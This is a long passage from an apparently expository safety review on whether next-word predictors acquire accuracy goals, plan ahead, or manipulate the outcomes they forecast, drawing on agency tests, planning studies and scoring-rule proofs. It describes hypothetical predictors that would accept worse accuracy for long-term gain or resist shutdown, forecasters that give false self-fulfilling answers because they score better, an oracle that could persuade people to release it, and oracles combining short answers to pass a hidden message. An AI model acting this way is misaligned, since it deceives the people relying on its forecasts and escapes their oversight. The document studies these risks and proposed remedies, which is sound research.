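Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, argue that behaviour alone isn't enough to identify a system's goals. A system may have a goal but fail at the task because it lacks the ability, and a system with a bad goal may behave well because good behaviour is useful to it. The researchers studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as it moved through small grid mazes towards a square they had told it to reach. They recorded its moves and trained probes to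 recover information from its internal activity.

The probes recovered plans several moves long and a rough map that included the approximate positions of the model and the target. The model's moves broadly agreed with what the probes found. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the target every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key. A habit of treating keys as useful would explain this behaviour as well as a desire for keys would.

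The experiment shows what evidence for an internal goal could look like, but it can't support link A, because GPT-OSS-20B has had post-training and its goal came from the prompt. The same paper mentions earlier work in which a network trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board that affected its predictions. This pure predictor did learn a model of what lay behind its data, but the model represented only how things are, and an accuracy goal would need a representation of how they should turn out.

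### Would it adapt if its outputs had different effects?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose a test for agency that doesn't require finding a goal inside the system. They count a system as an agent if changing the effects of its actions would change its behaviour. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water well, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

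The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can try to go left or right, but because of ice it reaches the square it chose only 75% of the time and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it tries to go left, the chance is 0.30. The experimenter then puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. Trying to go left now gives the 0.70 chance, so a mouse that wants cheese will switch.

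Two more tests identify what the mouse wants. The experimenter can stop the cheese from depending on the mouse's position, for instance by handing it out at random. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. The experimenter can also make the mouse's choice have no effect. If the mouse keeps changing its behaviour anyway, it wasn't doing so for the sake of a result.

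With machines, the verdict depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat carries on as before and fails the test. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning in the same way. The training process counts as an agent, but the finished policy, with its parameters frozen, in general doesn't. The same reasoning gives these results for a next-word predictor:

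| System | What changes | Does it adapt? |
|---|---|---|
| Rock in a pipe | The pipe becomes wider | No |
| Existing thermostat | The heater now cools the room | No |
| Thermostat and its designers | The heater now cools the room | Yes |
| Frozen next-word predictor | Software prints the least likely token | No, the same text still gets the same probabilities |
| Predictor and its training process | The penalty now rewards wrong predictions | Yes, training produces a different network |

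In one sense, training for accuracy does create a system directed at accuracy, but that system is the network together with its training process. It is directed at a low loss on the text it receives. When the text is stored, the network's outputs can't change the words, so the training process has no influence over the world to adapt to. The frozen network that people use is not directed at accuracy in this sense.

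The choice of boundary can hide an incentive as well as reveal one. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to remove a content recommender's incentive to change people's opinions by scoring it on the clicks predicted by a model of each user instead of actual clicks. The proposal fails if developers build the user model from past clicks, because a change in how people react to recommendations will then change the predicted clicks, and therefore what the system learns to recommend. By this test, the system is then influencing opinions in a goal-directed way. A developer who trains a predictor on people's reactions to its earlier answers should check for the same problem.

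*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the test relies on a distinction between ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position, and "mechanism" variables, such as the rule that sets how slippery the ice is, without defining what makes something a mechanism. If researchers describe the same situation with and without mechanism variables, the test finds an agent in one description and none in the other. The paper also calls the test theoretical rather than practical. Kenton and colleagues themselves accept that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the modeller includes.

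Language models are a more complicated case than the thermostat because someone can tell them about a change. A frozen network could in principle adapt to a description in its prompt, much as a person would. Suppose a base model is given a document explaining that a forecast of rain will now switch on sprinklers that wet the rain gauge, and its probability for "rain" goes up. It might be favouring the forecast that makes itself come true, which would be some evidence of an accuracy goal. Or it might have learned that authors who describe such a contraption usually go on to describe a forecast of rain, in which case it's just predicting the document. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to know how often real documents of this kind continue with "rain", and no such figure exists for a situation that nobody has written about.

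## Whether a predictor gives up accuracy now for easier words later

Suppose a network does have an accuracy goal. Link B is the claim that this goal extends beyond the next word, so the network would accept a worse score on one word to get better scores on later words. Whether it could gain from that trade depends on where the next word comes from.

### Teacher forcing

In ordinary training, the next word comes from the stored text, whatever the network predicted. If the ferry in the earlier example leaves from the north pier, a network that gave "harbour" a probability of 99% gets a large penalty and still has to predict the word after "north". Researchers call this teacher forcing. It lets the training program process all the positions in a passage at once, because no position depends on the prediction before it.

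During training, a distorted prediction therefore raises the penalty on its own word and can't lower the penalty on any later one. When the network is in use, its output becomes part of its input, so a distorted prediction could lead to text that is easier to continue. But no penalty is applied at that stage, so nothing rewards the network for distorting its predictions.

### A choice between two words

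Suppose the next word in a text is A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6. Only one word can follow A, but any of 16 equally likely words can follow B.

An honest forecaster gives A a probability of 0.4 and B a probability of 0.6. Its expected loss on the first word is −0.4 ln 0.4 − 0.6 ln 0.6, or 0.673 nats. Its loss on the second word is zero after A and ln 16 = 2.773 nats after B, for an average of 0.6 × 2.773 = 1.664 nats. The expected total is 2.34 nats.

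The table compares this forecaster with two that favour A. All three forecast the second word honestly. The middle column gives the expected total loss under teacher forcing, and the last column gives the score each would get for how predictable its own generated text was.

| Forecast for the first word | Loss on real text | Loss on its own text |
|---|---|---|
| A 40%, B 60% | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| A 99%, B 1% | 4.43 | 0.08 |
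| A 100%, B 0% | Infinite | 0 |

A generator scored on its own text would do best by always writing A, which earns a perfect score of zero. Under teacher forcing, the same policy scores terribly, because the real text continues with B 60% of the time and the network gave B zero probability. The network gets its best score under teacher forcing only when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs in the real text.

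However, the honest forecast also has the lowest total loss over both words. A network whose goal was to minimize total loss would therefore make the same predictions in training as a myopic network, which minimizes loss only on the current word. Training favors neither network, so a low training loss is no evidence for link B, but doesn't rule it out.

Training would probably remove a tendency to favour easy continuations if it showed up everywhere. The network's probabilities depend on the preceding text and not on who wrote it, so a general tilt towards A would also affect predictions of human text, where it would raise the loss. A tilt that appeared only in use could persist, but the network would have to detect from the text alone that it was in use. This might be possible, because generated text differs from human text in many small ways. Link B therefore requires the network to have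 some of the same self-knowledge that was a problem for the attention director argument.

A small tilt could change which word gets written. Some software always picks the most probable word, which would be B under the accurate forecast. If the predictor raised A from 40% to 51%, the same software would write A every time, and the predictor's average loss on real text would rise by only 0.024 nats at each such fork. Training would still work to remove that added loss, but slowly if such forks were rare.

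### Computing early what will help later

Training does reward one kind of preparation for later words. Most language models are transformers, networks that compute internal states at every position in the text. The network uses those states at later positions through a mechanism called attention, so the loss on the twentieth word depends partly on what the network computed at the fifth.

Let ℓⱼ be the loss at position j, and let θᵢ be the parameters as the network uses them at position i. (They are the same parameters everywhere, but it helps to keep their uses apart.) The training program adjusts the parameters using the gradient of the total loss:

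gradient = Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, with j running from i to n

The terms with j = i reward computing whatever helps with the current prediction, and the terms with j > i reward computing something now that helps with a later one. None of them rewards the network for changing which word comes next, because the words are fixed.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, tested how much of this preparation takes place. They compared two explanations for why a network's internal states contain information about later words. In "pre-caching", the network computes something that is useless now because it will help later. In "breadcrumbs", it computes what helps now, and this happens to help later too. To distinguish the two, they trained some networks with the j > i terms removed, which they call myopic training. This is stricter than the myopia in link B, because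 it restricts what the network computes as well as what it predicts.

The first experiment used an invented task that should require pre-caching. The network receives a series of random numbers. At each position it must usually return the current number x, but with probability p it must return the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. Computing ten sines at the last moment is hard for a small network, so it does better to compute each one when its number arrives. The normally trained networks did this even at p = 0.01, where there is about a 90% chance that no later answer will need a given sine. Their errors ranged from 0.003 to 0.096, compared with 0.97 to 1.26 for the myopic networks and 1.26 for always answering zero.

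Ordinary language gave a much smaller difference. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the design of GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, on 4.6 million short passages:

| Training | Loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| Normal | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Myopic, but reading earlier states from the normal network | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier states | 5.33 |

Removing the reward for preparation raised the loss by 0.12 nats, while removing access to earlier states raised it by 2.05. Most of the information the network uses from earlier positions is therefore there even when training doesn't reward preparation, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation.

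The third row comes closest to measuring the trade in link B. The network in that row could use all its computation on the current word, because another network had already done the preparation for later words, and its loss was 0.02 nats lower than the normal network's. So the normal network seems to give up a little accuracy now to make later words easier. It does this by using some of its computation on later words, not by giving a false forecast to bring about a different text.

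In tests on Pythia, a family of models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, myopic training worsened predictions more in larger models. Wu and colleagues started these tests with models that had already been trained normally, so some of the accuracy gap may reflect earlier learning that a short retraining didn't replace. All the models in their language experiments were trained only to predict the next word.

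How far ahead a network prepares also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much a network's internal states reveal about its later outputs. On text from an artificial grammar, the states mostly held information about the next few tokens. On a long path-finding task, they held a comparatively large amount of information about distant tokens, even when the network was trained only to predict the next token.

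### Planned rhymes

The best-known evidence of planning in a language model comes from rhyming poetry. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers approximated the model's internal activity with 30 million "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable word or idea. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

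When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. The planned word also influenced the words before it. For example, the "rabbit" features promoted "like", which set up the comparison.

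Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems, perhaps because their method missed some or because Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't always plan. Claude 3.5 Haiku is also a production model trained to do more than predict the next word, so the experiment can't show that next-word training alone produced the planning.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a model plans only if its internal representation of a later word both causes it to produce that word (forward planning) and shapes the earlier words so that the later one fits (backward planning). Decoding a later word from the network's activity with a probe isn't enough, since a later word can be predictable without planning.

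Their simplest test uses the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is". If the model is going to write "accountant", it should write "an" first. In the Qwen-3 family, the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Switching off the "accountant" features made the correct "an" less likely, and amplifying them fivefold in cases where a model had failed made "an" more likely.

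On couplets, the same models showed much less planning. The rhyme had little influence on most of the second line in the larger models, which attended to the end of the first line as they neared the end of the second. When the researchers changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to it didn't suit the new rhyme any better than the original words did, so there was little sign of backward planning. These Qwen-3 models had also been post-trained.

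Jacopin's experiments in *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) come closer to the question about pure predictors. He looked for the line-break plan in four base models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and didn't find it. Inserting a word's features at the line break made the new line start with that word in 703 of 720 samples, but didn't change the rhyme at the end. He then replaced the network's entire internal state at the line break with the state from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. This moved the rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

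The small models may still have used the rhyme by looking back at the earlier line when they had to produce the rhyming word, as the Qwen-3 models did. Jacopin treats his result as a limit on where the Claude finding applies, not as a refutation of it.

Other tests also find more planning in larger models, but they disagree about how large a model must be before it plans at all. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes on Qwen, Gemma and Llama models and found information about the rhyme mainly at the last word of the first line and at the line break, though only larger models had it at the line break. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports planning even in the smallest models it tested, though it was weaker there. The studies probably disagree partly because they count different things as planning. Most of these experiments also used models that are small by 2026 standards, so the largest base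 models may plan more than Jacopin's do.

### Planning a word and steering towards an easy one

A network can plan this way without having a goal of being accurate, on the next word or on later ones. Human poets plan their rhymes, so a network that predicts poetry well needs some way to anticipate them. Likewise, a writer chooses "an" because the next word will be "accountant", so predicting "an" well requires some way to anticipate that word.

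Suppose, for illustration, that real texts continue the sentence about financial records with "an accountant" 60% of the time, and otherwise with "a" and one of several other jobs. A good predictor would represent "accountant" early and give "an" a probability of 0.6. A network that steered towards easy text would also represent "accountant" early, but when generating text it would write "an" much more than 60% of the time, because the next word would then be certain. Researchers couldn't tell the two networks apart by finding the "accountant" feature. They would have to compare how often the model writes "an" with how often people do in the same context.

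Even that comparison could mislead, because base models sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase, which makes their text extremely predictable and might look like steering. But a passage that has already repeated a phrase four times is quite likely to repeat it again, so an accurate forecast can keep the loop going. Ordinary training does nothing directly to prevent these loops, because it never scores the network on text the network generated. The repetition would count as steering only if the network produced it because it makes later words easier to predict.

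Hanna and Ameisen cite a suggestion by Bachmann and Nagarajan that teacher forcing may even discourage useful planning, since a network that fails to produce "an" receives it from the real text anyway. Hanna and Ameisen think that planning is hard for a network to learn, so it may develop only after simpler ways to reduce the loss run out. Steering towards easy text should be even less likely to develop, because under teacher forcing it would use some of the network's capacity without ever reducing the loss. Hanna and Ameisen expect more pressure to plan in models that must continue from their own earlier words, as happens in some reinforcement learning.

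### The case for assuming myopia

*No, really, it predicts next tokens*, a forum post, takes the strongest position against link B, claiming that a pure predictor would never depart from its best prediction of the next token, even to avoid being shut down. It would output the most likely continuation, such as a line from a pop song, even if only the word "no" would keep it running. The post argues that training has shaped every part of the network to predict, and that any separate goal would have to make the predictions worse to have any effect. A footnote limits this claim to training on stored text and says the post is less confident about systems that learn by interacting with the world.

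The argument holds for situations like those in the training text, where training penalizes worse predictions. "Never" is too strong, because training doesn't test the network in situations the text doesn't cover. A commenter also objected that some predictions, such as the best move in a chess position, seem to require an internal search, and that the training objective doesn't determine what a part of the network that searches would come to prefer.

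*Conditioning Predictive Models* is more cautious. It assumes that a predictive model is myopic, and so wouldn't turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions unless it was predicting an agent that would. But the paper says this assumption could be false. A language model might instead be an agent that maximises its accuracy over a long period, and such an agent might accept low accuracy on some steps to make later predictions easier.

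The paper gives several reasons to expect a predictor to be myopic, meaning that it wouldn't give up accuracy now to make later words easier to predict. Next-word training doesn't directly reward any long-term aim, so acquiring one would be an extra step. A network would also need to understand its own situation before it could scheme, and that understanding improves its accuracy only a little. And because prediction is already a simple goal, training is less likely to replace it with some other simple goal.

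The argument from simplicity is weaker than it looks as a defence against link B, because "predict this word well" and "predict all my words well" are about equally simple goals. It does favour a goal of prediction over, say, a goal of making paperclips. The better argument is that a long-term goal brings no benefit under teacher forcing, so training is unlikely to build one from nothing. However, a network may already contain most of the parts of such a goal.

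*Conditioning Predictive Models* raises this possibility itself. People pursue long-term aims, and a network that predicts what they write needs some way of working out how they would pursue them. Further training could repurpose that machinery from predicting what a person would do to choosing the network's own outputs. The paper says this is especially likely with reinforcement learning. It also expects that understanding its own situation will eventually become the most efficient way for a network to improve its predictions, so the protection its ignorance provides may not last.

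Another failure would not require link B. A capable predictor has to manage its own attention and computing time, and it might come to treat the rest of the world as one more resource for making predictions. Even a network that considered only the current word could then have a use for more hardware. Cohen and Hutter's reply to the attention director argument gives a reason to doubt that this would happen. *Conditioning Predictive Models* expresses less confidence that it wouldn't, and says it would be very hard to detect from behaviour alone unless researchers could fool the model about its own situation. The paper expresses the hope that either networks naturally learn a boundary between themselves and the world, or tools for examining their internal activity could confirm that they have one.

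## Predictions that change what they predict

A myopic predictor never accepts a worse score now to make later words easier. It can still improve its score by influencing the world if its current answer affects the event it predicts. For example, if a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of a bank run, a high forecast makes a run more likely because readers rush to withdraw their money, while a low one leads them to leave it in the bank. The AI gives one answer and receives one score, so link C, the claim that influence improves the score, can hold without link B.

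Researchers call this performative prediction, a term that Hudson traces to a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues. Hudson's examples include inflation forecasts, which change how people spend, and crime forecasts, which change where the police go. LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* distinguishes forecasts that make themselves more likely from those that make themselves less likely. People tend to distrust self-fulfilling forecasts even though they come true, and *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) defends that distrust.

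### Predict-O-Matic

The best-known treatment of the problem in AI safety is Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), about a machine that answers questions about the future for people who then act on its answers. An engineer in the story points out that if the machine takes its own answer into account, the probability of what it predicts becomes the "probability of an event given that event". That probability is always one, so any answer would look right to the machine.

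Two days later, John_Maxwell (2019) argued in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* that a predictor wouldn't make self-fulfilling prophecies by default. Machine learning programs treat data about themselves like any other data, and he expected this to stay true as they improve. The predictor's picture of the world might include a box called Predict-O-Matic, but it would have no special awareness that it was that box. It also couldn't use its answer as an input, because it doesn't have the answer until it finishes computing it.

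Maxwell contrasts this with a famous stock analyst who thinks a company is overvalued. Before publishing, the analyst realises that the column would make investors sell, so the shares would no longer be overvalued. The analyst therefore looks for a forecast that will still be true after people have read it, which is called a fixed point. Maxwell claims that somebody would have to build in this search as an extra step.

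A commenter called evhub disagreed, arguing that if the training data forces a network to model itself, the network contains its prediction process twice, once in the machinery it runs on and once in its model of the world. Training favours simple networks, so it should merge the two. Maxwell replied that a network can easily predict its own outputs without recognising itself as an entity, and neither persuaded the other. Lukas Finnveden made more progress by distinguishing two kinds of training data. He agreed with Maxwell about training on a fixed set of past situations and outcomes. But if the machine makes live forecasts and training scores them against what happens next, he expected training to select for machines that find fixed points.

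Other replies showed that self-awareness may not be needed. Vanessa Kosoy described a machine that prints either "A" or "B". When it prints "A", A happens 99% of the time, and when it prints "B", B always happens. The machine is designed as if its forecasts had no effect, and it learns only how often each outcome occurs. If it prints "B" half the time, B happens 50.5% of the time, so it raises its estimate and prints "B" a little more often. Eventually it prints only "B", although no part of it prefers B.

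The prize went to a commenter called Bunthut, for a case in which a false belief makes itself true. Suppose the machine believes that "the metal box on your desk" makes whichever self-fulfilling prophecy leads to the most paperclips. Someone asks the machine how likely their digital records are to survive for a century. That depends on how well the owner protects them, which depends on the box's answer. Less secure records would mean more paper, and so more paperclips. The machine therefore expects the box to give the lowest probability that would come true once announced. Since that probability would then be correct, the machine announces it. It acts as if it wanted paperclips because it expected the box to do so.

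Maxwell accepted much of this a month later in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, which describes three ways a machine might still make self-fulfilling predictions. A machine's model of the world might include another predictor that is always right, and the machine might revise its story of the future until that predictor's forecast matches what happens next. It might simulate itself simulating itself, with each layer working out how the world would respond to the forecast from the layer below. Or its operators might keep asking it the same question, giving it its previous answer each time, until the answer stops changing. Maxwell conceded in the comments that the first of these wasn't certain to happen.

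A related worry from these forum discussions involves a simple reasoning error. A machine might predict that X is likely and Y is unlikely, then learn that announcing X would cause Y. It should raise its estimate of Y. If it lowers its estimate of X instead, it has chosen its answer partly for its consequences, even though nobody gave it a reason to do so.

A predictor can influence the world in these ways without trying to, and could do serious damage. Link C is the separate claim that a system aiming at a good score would have a reason to choose an answer for its effect on the world. We can check that claim with arithmetic.

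### When a false forecast scores better

Suppose a newspaper announces that a petrol shortage will happen with probability q. Some readers respond by filling their tanks early, so the true chance is 0.2 + 0.5q. An honest forecast has to match the chance that results from announcing it, so q = 0.2 + 0.5q, which gives q = 0.4. The expected log loss of that forecast is 0.673 nats.

| Announced chance | True chance | Entropy | KL divergence | Expected log loss |
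|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 0.562 | 0.092 | 0.655 |
| 17.6% | 28.8% | 0.600 | 0.038 | 0.638 |
| 28.8% | 34.4% | 0.644 | 0.007 | 0.651 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.673 | 0 | 0.673 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.693 | 0.020 | 0.714 |

The forecaster scores best by announcing about a 17.6% chance of a shortage, which is false because the true chance is then 28.8%. The false announcement adds 0.038 nats of divergence. But it also calms readers, which makes a shortage less likely and the outcome easier to predict, reducing entropy by 0.073 nats. Correcting the announcement to 28.8% wouldn't make it accurate, because the true chance would then rise to 34.4%.

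This doesn't contradict the fact that log loss is a proper scoring rule, since the forecast affects the outcome here.

The Brier score does worse in this example. Its expected penalty is 0.2 + 0.1q, which is lowest when the forecast is 0%, even though a shortage then has a 20% chance of happening. Under log loss, 0% is never the best forecast for something that might happen, because the penalty would be infinite if it happened.

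In this example the forecaster's dishonesty happens to make a shortage less likely, which the readers might well welcome. Suppose instead that the chance of a shortage were 0.3 + 0.5q, so that the honest forecast was 60%. This is the same problem with "shortage" and "no shortage" swapped, so the best-scoring announcement would be 82.4% and the true chance would rise to 71.2%. The forecaster scores better by making the outcome more predictable, whether that makes a shortage more or less likely.

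### Several honest answers

A forecast can also have more than one fixed point, and then insisting on honesty doesn't settle what happens. Oesterheld and colleagues give the bank run this formula, where q is the announced chance:

true chance = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9)

The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. A newspaper that announces a 10% chance of a run will be right, and one that announces 90% will also be right. For the bank's customers, these are very different futures. The log loss is the same for both:

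| Announced chance of a run | True chance | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 8.6% | 0.301 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.325 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.673 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.325 |
| 97.3% | 93.7% | 0.252 |

A predictor limited to honest answers would reject 60% as too uncertain and have no reason to prefer 10% to 90%. If it can also give false answers, its loss is lowest when it announces a 97.3% chance of a run, which makes the true chance 93.7%. With a slightly different formula, the predictor could prefer the calm outcome, but its choice would still depend on which future is easier to predict.

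The preference for extreme answers is general. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if one fixed point lies between others, as 60% does here, some other fixed point always has a better expected score, whatever strictly proper scoring rule is in use. (Strictly proper means that honesty is the only best answer when forecasts have no influence.)

### How dishonest the best answer is

The problem in the petrol example can arise with any strictly proper scoring rule. For each such rule, Oesterheld and colleagues show how to construct a situation in which there is only one honest forecast and another forecast scores better. This is possible even when changing the forecast by one percentage point moves the true chance by less than one point.

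Their more striking theorem covers situations drawn at random. If the link between announcement and outcome is smooth and varied enough, there is zero probability that the best-scoring forecast is also honest. (The theorem leaves out forecasts that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.) For two outcomes, the reason fits on one line. Write f(q) for the true chance when q is announced, and G(q) for the expected score of an honest forecaster when the true chance is q. If the best announcement lies strictly between 0 and 1, it satisfies

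q − f(q) = f′(q) × G′(q) / G″(q)

The left side is the error in the announcement. On the right, f′ is the forecast's influence, or how much the true chance moves when the announcement changes slightly. G′ is the reward for making the event more likely, and G″ is how strongly the scoring rule penalizes false reports. The error is zero, making an honest forecast optimal, only if the forecast has no influence at that point or G′ is zero. For log loss and the Brier score, G′ is zero only at 50%.

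The same relation implies that, under log loss, a forecast's error can't be more than about 0.224 times the greatest influence the forecast can have. The petrol forecast has an influence of 0.5, so its error can be at most 11.2 percentage points, which is exactly the gap between 17.6% and 28.8%. A forecast with an influence of 0.02 would be wrong by less than half a point. This seems tolerable for most questions that people might ask an oracle, though a limit on error doesn't limit how bad the forecast's consequences are.

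Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes, using the quadratic score, which is equivalent to the Brier score. They drew 1,000 random linear links between the announcement and the outcome, and 948 of the runs finished within the time limit. The distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10 and exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of the cases. This distance is the square root of the summed squared errors, so with two outcomes 0.10 would mean being wrong by about seven percentage points. The honest forecast's distance from an even spread over the five outcomes was a somewhat better predictor of the error than the strength of the announcement's influence. Because the links were invented, these figures don't show how large the errors would be for real questions.

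All of this applies to a forecaster that chooses among forecasts by comparing the scores it expects, including the effect each forecast would have on the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a system could instead treat the outcome as fixed, fit its forecast to it, observe the new outcome and repeat. In the petrol example, a forecaster that began at 17.6% would move to 28.8%, then 34.4%, then 37.2%, and settle at 40%. Its final forecast would be honest, and it would never choose a forecast for making the world more predictable.

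With the bank run, the result of this procedure depends on where it starts. A forecaster that began at 50% would move down to 10%, and one that began at 70% would move up to 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues think such a system would probably be safer, since it doesn't choose between fixed points to serve a goal, though the bank's customers could still be unlucky with the starting point. Hudson lists conditions under which a model might learn to exploit its influence instead, such as when it compares possible forecasts by their expected score.

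### Changing the scoring rule

One remedy is to keep publishing the forecasts but score them with a rule that makes lying less worthwhile. The formula for the error shows that G′ must be small compared with G″. Oesterheld and colleagues use exponential rules, for which G′ is e^(kq) and G′/G″ is 1/k everywhere. A large enough k therefore makes the error arbitrarily small.

In the petrol example, k = 50 limits the error to one percentage point. The best-scoring announcement is 42%, and the true chance is then 41%. This is a big improvement on log loss, where the announcement was 17.6%.

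But such a rule penalizes mistakes very unevenly. With k = 50, the penalty for a small mistake is about 4,000 times as large when the true chance is two-thirds as when it is one-half. A network trained with it would learn a lot about some probabilities and almost nothing about others. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with a similarly tight guarantee has this problem, and that the problem grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

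Exponential rules also reward some honest answers more than others. The rule above gives more reward for high probabilities, so it would lead to the bank run. Its mirror image gives more reward for low probabilities and would lead to the calm outcome, but a developer would have to know in advance which outcome was the good one.

The method fails with three or more outcomes. For a given amount of influence, no proper scoring rule can then guarantee that the best-scoring answer's error will stay below a certain level. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this unavoidable error shrinks only in proportion to the influence. A next-word predictor chooses among a vocabulary of many tokens, so replacing log loss can't be relied on to make it honest about text that it influences.

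### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, remove the influence instead of adjusting the reward for it. They call their design a counterfactual oracle, and it works like this:

1. Someone asks a question that an automatic system will later be able to check, such as a company's profit next quarter.
2. The oracle produces its answer, and a random draw decides whether anyone will see it.
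3. Usually people do see it. The oracle is shut down first and receives a reward of zero, whatever it answered.
4. Occasionally the system hides the answer from everyone, which is called an erasure. It waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.

The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads it. An unread answer can't affect the outcome, so honesty is optimal again. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume, as a worst case, that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and knows a message that would persuade people to release it. It would still gain nothing by sending the message, because it gets no reward whenever someone could read it.

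One experiment tested the idea with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a forecast was published, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from forecasts that were erased instead of published. Its error on those fell to zero, but its published forecasts remained wrong. For example, a company that would have earned 6 without a published forecast earned 7.8 after the network predicted 6. The correct published forecast would have been 10.5, the fixed point at which the forecast equals the resulting profit.

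The drawback is that the oracle describes a world in which it said nothing. Sometimes that is what people want. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) gives the example of asking about future risks, where a good warning should lead people to prevent what it describes. But an investor who wants to know what next quarter's profit will be once everyone has read the forecast gets the wrong number.

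This method also has practical drawbacks. If one answer in 100 is erased and scored, collecting 1,000 scored answers takes about 100,000 questions. An oracle asked whether a medical treatment works gives a useful answer only if someone will still test the treatment after its answer is erased unread. The operators also must not put an erased question to a second oracle, because the first might predict that they will, and its answer would then describe a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

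*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which answers are erased only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning, so nobody has to throw away real answers. Maxwell has an even simpler suggestion, which is to ask the predictor what would happen if everyone ignored its answer, and perhaps the answers of any other powerful predictor. People could check such an answer against events only if they really did ignore it. Bengio and colleagues take a related approach in their Scientist AI, treating predictions as interventions.

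The safety of the counterfactual oracle also depends on its internal goal. If its only goal were the reward from the current question, it would behave as described. If its goal were to be right in the answers people read, or to get a high reward over many years, a persuasive message might still help it. Armstrong and O'Rourke also state that the automatic checker must be safe from manipulation.

Their other design is a low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a short list of answers that people consider safe. This makes it hard for the oracle to send a persuasive message but does not prevent self-fulfilling forecasts. An oracle asked which share is most likely to rise can make a share rise by naming it, and Armstrong and O'Rourke count such questions among the worst to ask. The design also requires that the oracle's goal concern only its next answer, because a series of harmless answers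 could add up to a dangerous one. Two five-bit oracles can together pick out one of 1,024 messages, even if all 32 possible answers from each are safe on their own.

### Making predictors compete

People often want forecasts to help them choose what to do. They can ask what would happen under each possible action and then pick one, so that the forecast no longer affects the outcome once the action is fixed. But the forecast still affects which action they pick, which is how the adviser in Othman and Sandholm's example gained by lying. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike prevents such lying by a single adviser. A rule that favoured good outcomes could work, but someone would first have to specify which outcomes are good.

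Hudson's solution is again to score at least two advisers relative to each other. Each one's score is how much it beats the others' average. The scores add up to zero, so an adviser gains nothing by steering the decision-maker towards a predictable action.

The decision-maker also needs a rule for when forecasts disagree. In Hudson's main version, the decision-maker believes the most favourable forecast for each action and takes the action that looks best on those forecasts. The proof works roughly as follows with Othman and Sandholm's numbers, where the true chances of a good result are 50% and 25%.

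- If one adviser says 20% for the better action, a rival can say 50%. The decision-maker believes the rival and takes that action. The liar's expected log loss is 0.916 nats and the rival's is 0.693, so the rival comes out 0.223 nats ahead.
- If one adviser says 90% for the worse action, the decision-maker takes it. A rival who honestly said 25% has an expected loss of 0.562 nats, and the liar has one of 1.753.

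In either case, some adviser could get a positive expected score by being honest. At an equilibrium, no adviser can do better by changing its own forecasts, and every adviser's expected score is zero, so neither case can be an equilibrium. In the only remaining equilibria, all the advisers are honest about the best action and the decision-maker takes it.

Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat outcomes alike, only zero-sum scoring achieves this. So developers who want honest advice would probably have to set up the competition deliberately.

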